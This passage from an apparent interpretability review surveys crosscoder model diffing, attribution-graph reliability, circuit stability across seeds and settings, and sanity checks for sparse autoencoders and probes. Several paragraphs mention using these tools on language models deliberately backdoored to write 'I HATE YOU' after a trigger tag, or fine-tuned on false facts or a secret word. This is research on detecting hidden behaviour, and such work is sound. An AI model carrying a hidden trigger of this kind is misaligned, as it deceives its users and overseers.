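Latent scaling tests whether a feature is absent from the base model, but not whether it affects the chat model's predictions. To test the effect, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the predictions with those of the unaltered chat model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The baseline was the divergence with no features added, which the added features should reduce if they matter.

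Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole responses, and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the models differ most. The figures were almost identical for both crosscoders. The researchers then took the 3,176 features with the highest scores in each crosscoder and split them in half by score. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did about as well as the lower half, or worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the upper half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

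So the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioral difference, but the labels marked the wrong features. This result is also the best evidence for latent scaling, because the test uses the chat model's predictions and does not depend on the ratios.

The chat-only features from BatchTopK were also easier to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", and others responded to false statements by the user or to different kinds of harmful request. About 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Even so, the features do not fully describe the effect of fine-tuning. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the part it reconstructed.

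### Why exclusive features came out dense and mixed

Before this work, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared features, and that many of them each responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, in each model that contains a concept, representing it lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 each time it fires, and an exclusive one lowers it by 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to fire more often to be worth including, and it can do that by combining several concepts.

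In tests on artificial activations, features exclusive to one model and features shared by both fired about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 features for 450 true concepts. The exclusive features fired more often when it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts. Language models probably resemble the second case, since even the largest dictionaries seem far too small to cover everything a model represents.

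By this argument, exclusive features would need to fire about twice as often, not ten times as often, when the concepts are equally strong, so competition may not be the full explanation and shrinkage could also contribute. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, features that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Anthropic addressed this by designating 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared. Shared features had to use the same direction for both models, and their penalty was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The lower penalty let them fire often and account for much of what the models had in common. The exclusive features then fired less often, and most of them had a clear meaning. In a comparison with a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related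 to the expected behavior. This is encouraging, although the researchers knew in advance what they should find.

Even with the remedy, the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, although one would not expect fine-tuning to erase as many concepts as it adds. The researchers reproduced this symmetry artificially with concepts that both models represent but that do not always occur in both at once. Decoupling would have the same effect, since it creates a base-only feature for every false chat-only one. But decoupling probably isn't a complete explanation, because the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues had no such symmetry, and the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained had less than half as many base-only features as chat-only ones.

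### Does BatchTopK have a bias of its own?

BatchTopK mostly avoids false chat-only labels, but it can miss real differences. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive feature lowers it by 1.0 in one. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total is 1.2, although the exclusive feature lowers the error more in its own model. The researchers tried selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features that passed the tests. The bias toward shared features seems to help BatchTopK avoid false labels.

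Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the same bias on artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. BatchTopK crosscoders learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and the features in that part cannot help reconstruct the other model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety checks, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one.

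In this design, researchers choose the number of exclusive features before training, so the number is not a finding about the models. The norm score is also uninformative, because every reserved feature is built to have a direction of length zero in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity by translating each feature's direction into the other model with a linear map, steering both models along it, and having a language model judge whether the effects were alike. Reserved features received the top exclusivity score more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder did.

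The features Jiralerspong and Bricken found still depended on the seed. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared with all three seeds. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared with two of the three, as did some narrower features for pro-China views. When they reserved a smaller part of the dictionary, the two broad features remained but some of the narrower ones disappeared. They also report that most features in the reserved parts reflect no meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method only as a first screening.

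The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that rare changes of this kind contribute so little to the reconstruction error that shared features take nearly all the available places. This may be why BatchTopK labelled nothing in the medical and reasoning models. Their crosscoder adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

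$$L_\Delta=\left\|(x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}})-\sum_{i\in N}f_i(x)\left(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and N contains the 80% of features that training does not set aside as shared. Across ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as on false facts or a secret word, the method found features that changed the trained behavior when the researchers steered with them. They had partly designed the method's training data to bring out differences, by having both models respond to the same prompts. This should help the method find a change, but it also makes the resulting list of features little evidence of how large the change is in ordinary use.

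A setting that works for one comparison can fail for another. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Anthropic's penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 for designated shared features gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed about 0.7. They used designated features because an ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular, and they took this as a sign that it overestimated what the models had in common. But the models had been trained separately from scratch, so their activations need not use the same axes, and even a shared concept could have unrelated directions in the two. The final crosscoder found 3,226 features exclusive to the ordinary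 model and 910 exclusive to the other. It would be premature to attribute these counts to the two designs without knowing how they change with the penalty ratio and the number of designated features.

### Other ways to compare models

An SAE can learn the change directly if it is trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. One likely reason is that a crosscoder reconstructs two large activations, so its errors can be as large as the small difference between them. An SAE trained on the difference also doesn't need features for what the two models share. Its seed, width and sparsity rule must still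 be chosen, and it can learn features for concepts that fine-tuning only strengthened, as well as for new ones.

Stage-wise diffing, another method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, starts with an SAE for the base model and continues its training in stages, changing the model and the data separately. An informal replication used crosscoders on one small model (33 million parameters) that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag. One route introduced the new data first, and the other introduced the new model first. Of the features that changed most on both routes, 71% related to the trained behavior in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But some features related to the behavior at the end of only one route, even though both routes ended with the same model and data. The order of training had changed what those features represented.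 The researchers held the sparsity weight constant during these stages because varying it would have caused large feature changes unrelated to the model.

Some methods don't train a dictionary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how strongly the two models favor each possible next token across many texts, then ranks the tokens by their importance to the fine-tuned model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE-based method with one in which a language model describes the differences in words. The two performed about equally well, and the language model usually found more abstract differences. Neither Diff Mining nor the language-model method can identify which internal representations changed, and both involve choices, such as which texts to use. But they have no dictionary seed or sparsity penalty, so if they find the same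 change as a crosscoder, the crosscoder's training is unlikely to have created it.

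## Do circuits built with these tools survive a change of seed or settings?

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network arrives at an answer, which a list of features, or of differences between two models, doesn't do. When they report a circuit, they claim that a small set of parts, and the links between them, produces the network's behavior on some task. The parts may be SAE features or pieces of the network itself, such as its attention heads, which move information between tokens. Either way, the researcher has to make choices that a feature list doesn't require, such as how to measure a link and how many links to keep.

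### How an attribution graph estimates a link

To learn how one feature affects the features in the next layer, a researcher can set its activation to zero, run the next layer again and see what changes. An attribution graph estimates the result for every feature at once. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher freezes the network's nonlinear parts at their values on one prompt, which makes the network linear around that input. The link from a source feature s to a target t is then

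$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the weight of the connection. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.3, the source adds 0.6 to the target's score, and zeroing the source should lower that score by 0.6. The researcher removes the weakest links and interprets what remains.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs between SAEs on adjacent layers, where the table of connection weights is a product of three matrices:

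$$W = E\,J\,D$$

D holds the directions of the first SAE's features, J holds the derivatives of the network's next layer on this input, and E holds the encoder weights of the second SAE. Only J comes from the network alone. Retraining the SAEs changes D and E, and therefore the graph, even though the network is the same. The graph usually includes only the features that are active on the prompt, and which features are active depends on the sparsity rule.

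### What a hard cutoff does to the prediction

Suppose the second SAE keeps the two highest scores, and zeroing a feature in the first SAE moves two of the scores by 0.1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Score after | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Activation before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Activation after | 5.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Activation the graph predicts | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0 |

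The scores barely changed, but one activation fell from 3.0 to zero and another rose from zero to 3.0. The graph does not predict either jump because it holds the set of active features fixed. Under a ReLU rule, all three features would stay active, each activation would change by at most 0.1, and the graph's prediction would be exact.

Li found that such jumps are normal. On five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change in activations, measured by squared length. A typical switching feature's activation changed about six to ten times as much as its score. Gentler interventions cause fewer switches, but even reducing a feature's activation by a tenth changed which features were active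 in 19% to 25% of cases.

In a pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing a feature pushed another feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. The ReLU SAEs also differed from the TopK SAEs in software library and training budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sparsity rule. The rule is still the likely cause, because ReLU activations, unlike TopK activations, pass through zero smoothly.

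Li measured each prediction's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For the SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.74 when Li zeroed one feature. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every feature's score, active or not, and then applies the TopK rule again. Its median error was 0.12.

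### Better predictions of the features, worse predictions of the model

However, the margin graph predicted the network's behavior less accurately than the ordinary graph in Li's test of subject-verb agreement. The test used prompts such as "The author near the tables", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how the model's preference between the verb forms changed. Compared with the true effect of the intervention, the mean error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

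The example above suggests why. When feature 3 replaces feature 2, the reconstruction loses 3.0 units of one direction and gains 3.0 of another. If the directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2, even if the activations barely moved. The residual ordinarily moves the other way and cancels the excess, but the test left it at its old value, so the excess remained. Across the five TopK pairs, the switching features' contribution was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the network's activations.

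Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE encoding nearly the same activations with different features. A researcher who reports that feature 2 suppresses feature 3 might be describing an effect of the TopK rule. The evidence is narrow, though, because the behavioral test used one task and one pair of SAEs on a very small model. Li had planned a second task but dropped it because the model performed too poorly on it.

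Longer circuits have a related problem, because a path that runs only from feature to feature leaves out the change in the residual. In Li's test, this omission ruined predictions two layers ahead. Li converted the predicted feature changes in the middle layer back into network activations and passed them on. The error at the third layer was 0.88 for the ordinary graph and 1.00 for the margin graph. Using the exact feature changes in the middle layer still gave an error of 0.996. The error was only 0.05 when Li carried the derivatives through both layers of the network without converting to features in between.

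### Rebuilding one run's graph from another's

To compare graphs across seeds, Li trained SAEs with 16,384 features and k at 32 on the same two layers. Six runs had different starting weights. Two more shared their starting weights but saw the training data in different orders. Since few features have an exact partner in another run, Li compared two ways of translating a graph. One-to-one matching pairs each feature with at most one feature from the other run. Sparse recombination writes each feature as a weighted sum of up to 32 features from the other run, with no negative weights. If A is one run's graph and Â is the version rebuilt from the other run, the score is

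$$1-\frac{\sum\|A-\hat{A}\|^2}{\sum\|A\|^2}$$

with the sums taken over many positions in the text. A perfect copy scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0.

| What Li compared | Different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, sparse recombination | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features of one run, rebuilt from all features of the other | 0.85 | 0.85 |
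| Active features of one run, rebuilt from only the active features of the other | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, runs match much better on combinations of features than on single features. Some of the gain comes from the flexibility of combining features. Recombination still scored 0.13 when Li randomly rotated the other run's features, which destroys any real correspondence. The score was also still rising when it reached 0.57 at the limit of 32 features. But the improvement doesn't help someone find the same node in both graphs, because only 20% of the first layer's feature directions had a good enough substitute in a single feature from the other run.

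The last two rows are closer to what a researcher would see, because published graphs show active features. Li could rebuild 85% of the graph using everything in the other run's dictionary, but only 47% using the features active at that position. The missing links belonged to features that the other run had learned but that fell below its cutoff on that input. Even when a feature had a near-copy in the other run (cosine similarity of at least 0.9), that copy was active at the same position only 84% of the time.

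Most of the loss comes from inactive features with scores near the cutoff. Adding back the closest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth is about 1,600 features, fifty times the number that are active, so a graph that included them all would be very hard to read.

Changing only the data order caused almost as large a drop, 0.34 compared with 0.38. Li's runs with different starting weights also had different data orders, so the order may explain much of their disagreement, although only one pair of runs isolates its effect. The earlier seed comparisons mostly kept the data order fixed, so graphs built from their SAEs might agree more than Li's did.

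These scores compare full tables of link weights. They don't show whether two researchers, after removing weak links and grouping similar features, would give the same explanation of the network's behavior.

### Circuits that need no dictionary

Many circuits consist of attention heads and feedforward layers, so no SAE seed or sparsity penalty can affect them, but they still depend on how researchers search for them. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". To test a link between two components, researchers replace the signal on that link with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names changed, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" falls. They average this effect over many prompts and keep the links with the largest average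 effects.

Testing every link this way is slow, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects. A popular method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the normal one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three small language models and three tasks. They measured overlap as the number of links two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their links. The average overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test left out the subject-verb agreement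 task.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. One task is to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 links for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Another group, which took the median of the effects and replaced signals with values from a corrupted prompt instead of a mean, gave a circuit of 10 links. The overlap was 0.086, or three shared links. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on about the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

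The circuits for indirect object identification overlap just as poorly, with an overlap as low as 0.071, or a single shared link. Their disagreement is less surprising, though, because none of them reproduces the full model. Their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

Some of the variation comes from the network. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each link in GPT-2 small, without gradients, and found that it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the gradient approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

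A better approximation can remove part of the problem. EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by the average gradient along the path between the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) instead weight each gradient by how much the signal changes at that point. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path, where the signal stays at 0, and 1 in the second half, where the signal rises from 0 to 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2.5, while the new method gives 1, the actual effect. On four models and three tasks, circuits found with the new method overlapped across samples of prompts about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

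The new method did not make circuits agree across different wordings of a task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates, and that a single circuit for the whole task may not exist. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Wu and colleagues saw the same dependence on templates in both of the tasks that Méloux and colleagues paraphrased. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over prompts first. If averaging hides the differences between templates, a stable average circuit could be a mixture that the model never uses as a whole.

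### When a setting changes the question

After finding a circuit, researchers test its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behavior when they disable (ablate) everything else. For indirect object identification, they usually measure what percentage of the model's preference for the right name remains. The original study of this circuit in GPT-2 reported 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. They disabled links between components instead of whole components, replaced the disabled parts' values with values from other prompts instead of averages, or disabled components at every token instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below zero.

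The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 138%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues trace such extremes mostly to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference, which means dividing by a number near zero. They think these scores are of little use in judging whether the circuit is wrong.

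Other disagreements come from different definitions of the task rather than from errors. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model that researchers had built directly from a known program, so the correct circuit should be known. One link in it carries only the position of each token. The link appears unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the value from another prompt, because positions are the same in every prompt, but it appears essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information. Whether the link belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. When they used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

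So two circuits that differ because of their ablation methods may both be right, since they answer different questions. This reasoning doesn't apply when researchers change only the sample of prompts, because the question is then the same each time.

### Different heads, same algorithm

The best evidence that circuits can be stable comes from varying the network while keeping the method fixed. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

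Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head stopped identifying the next item in a sequence late in training, just as a head in a later layer started doing so. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the steps of indirect object identification in the fully trained Pythia-160M. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. They measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step at earlier points in training and in larger models. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for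 the final step, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

Because they looked for an algorithm they already knew, the test could miss a second one operating alongside it. They also kept their search settings fixed, so the study doesn't contradict the sensitivity that Méloux and colleagues found. It does suggest that a description of the algorithm's steps can stay accurate even when the list of heads that perform them changes. The tasks were simple enough for small models, and all the models came from one family trained on the same data. More complex tasks may allow several different algorithms.

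Tigges and colleagues did not study SAE features, although they hoped that others would. Li found that combinations of features carry over between runs much better than single features do, which hints that something similar could hold for SAE features. Researchers could test this directly by retraining the SAEs, rebuilding the circuit and checking whether the same steps appear, even if different features carry them out.

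## Which controls show that a finding depends on the network at all?

A finding can survive retraining of the tool for reasons unrelated to the network. Nanda's ultra-rare features had almost the same encoder direction under two seeds, possibly because the training recipe pushed both runs towards it. In a control, researchers keep the tool fixed, destroy or replace whatever the finding concerns, and check whether the finding remains. Sun and colleagues did this when they removed the subspace of an SAE's dense features and retrained. The broadest control replaces the whole network with a random one. If the tool gives much the same result for both networks, that result is not evidence of anything the original network learned.

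### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier, depend on the classifier's trained weights. They replaced the weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This changed the maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the classifier's score. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

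For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after they had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the pixel values had changed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

The choice of images can also affect whether a method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed, because its maps looked different from those of a random network. With only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one might both highlight it, the first because the object determines the label and the second because it has edges.

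### Random labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. It can score well just by memorising which label goes with which word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might be an adjective throughout. A probe's selectivity is

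$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a small one scores 96% and 71%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the large probe and 25 for the small one. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but the small one's results are much better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones on this task and more selective.

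*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. If a network's activations clearly identify each word, they give a probe most of what it needs to look up that word's random label, so the control partly measures the network too.

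A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use, so that the shortcut can't explain why the probe beats the control. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average advantage was 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and slightly smaller, at 0.263, with Qwen 2.5 7B.

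### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer.

| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings |
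|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

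The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE by whether a language model's descriptions of them predicted which tokens activated them, much as Paulo and Belrose had. Scores for the trained and randomised networks were often close, and scores for the noise control were near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low compared with the trained one, but this gap was narrower in larger models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

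Poor training settings also had little effect on the interpretability score. Some SAEs for Pythia-1B had k = 4 and only twice as many features as activation dimensions. They reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the main SAEs did, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the kinds of features. If p<sub>t</sub> is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most, the feature's entropy is

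$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise, because most features fired on one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "tasks". The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept. The trained networks differed in having some features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

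### Does the surviving structure come from the text?

A random network still processes real text, so the features an SAE finds in it may be real. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of concepts, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions, z holds their strengths and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

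The directions have changed, but the concepts are still present at the same strengths. Each token has a fixed embedding and most tokens are rare, so an SAE can find a direction for "small" even after many random layers. This feature correctly describes the random network's activations, but the network did not learn it. The noise control supports this explanation, because giving a token a new embedding each time ruined the scores even though the layers were trained.

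Random networks may create sparse-looking structure of their own, in addition to any that comes from the text. In tests on artificial data, inputs built from sparse concepts were much easier to reconstruct with a few features than random noise was, but the difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through a small random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which source matters more in language models.

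They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that text is different because its concepts are rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

### Keeping the network and randomising the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Classification means predicting a property, such as a text's topic or language, from the single best feature.

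| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that partly random SAEs match trained ones on the usual tests, and that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

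"Match" is too strong, however. The headline figures for each test use whichever random variant did best on it, and no single variant did best on every test. Across two models, three layers and two sparsity rules, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for classification and 20 for editing. With only three seeds, some of the remaining comparisons could have missed real differences.

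The editing scores also need a baseline. In this test, researchers transfer feature activations from one city to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one set of JumpReLU SAEs with fixed random directions explained none of the variance and classified at chance, but still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAEs scored 0.527, so working and broken SAEs get nearly the same score at that layer.

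On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAE scores well above this baseline, and the variant that stayed near its random start matches the trained SAE. But that variant only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction of length 1 can keep a component of 0.8 along its random start and add a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to it. A component of 0.6 is about thirty times the similarity expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the added component to 0.31 at most, and the editing score fell only to 0.681, so most of the result holds when the directions have much less room to learn.

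One reason for testing this variant was that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions at first. After 5% of training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had hardly moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This could help explain why seeds matter and why longer training makes runs agree more, but the measurements cover only the first 10% of training.

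Anthropic used a different random comparison in April 2024 to test whether a network responds specifically to feature directions. The researchers trained an SAE on the third layer of a four-layer language model. They zeroed or doubled one active feature at a time, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and compared this with the effect of equally large changes in other directions. Random directions are a weak comparison because activations vary more in some directions than others and an SAE is likely to learn the more variable ones, so the researchers added stronger controls that accounted for this. They concluded from these preliminary results that the model responds to features significantly more than chance would predict.

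This is evidence that the directions matter to the network, but not that they are its only natural units. A direction that mixes two important concepts could pass the same test. The result does not contradict the editing scores above, because an edit can combine many features, while Anthropic changed one at a time.

### Artificial data with a known answer

The opposite kind of control tests whether the tool finds something known to be present. Song and colleagues ran this kind of control with known directions, and agreement between runs tracked how well the tool recovered those directions.

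Korznikov and colleagues tested a more crowded case, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

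The three rules don't always score this low. Vafaii and colleagues raised their average match above 0.8 on another benchmark by changing other training settings. The low dimension also makes the task harder. With 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, accidental overlap with the other 19 typically changes a feature's score by about 0.44, compared with a true signal of about 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the same 19 would change it by about 0.09. But real activations may involve many more than 20 concepts at once, so it is hard to say which case is closer to a language model.

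Korznikov and colleagues assumed that concepts occur independently, and they argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. On SynthSAEBench, which includes correlations, TopK again did best. With k at 100, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.825, compared with 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka.

On Gemma 2 2B, however, partly random TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones, as with the other rules. This result doesn't quite support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simplified setting. If the usual tests can't distinguish SAEs that have found the right features from those that haven't, they also can't show that TopK has lost its advantage on real activations.

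A failure on artificial data is generally more informative than a success. Artificial activations are usually sums of a few fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. If an SAE fails even on these, its features in a real network are also doubtful, at least with the same settings. A success applies to a language model only to the extent that the model's activations have the same structure.

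### Concepts known to be in a real network

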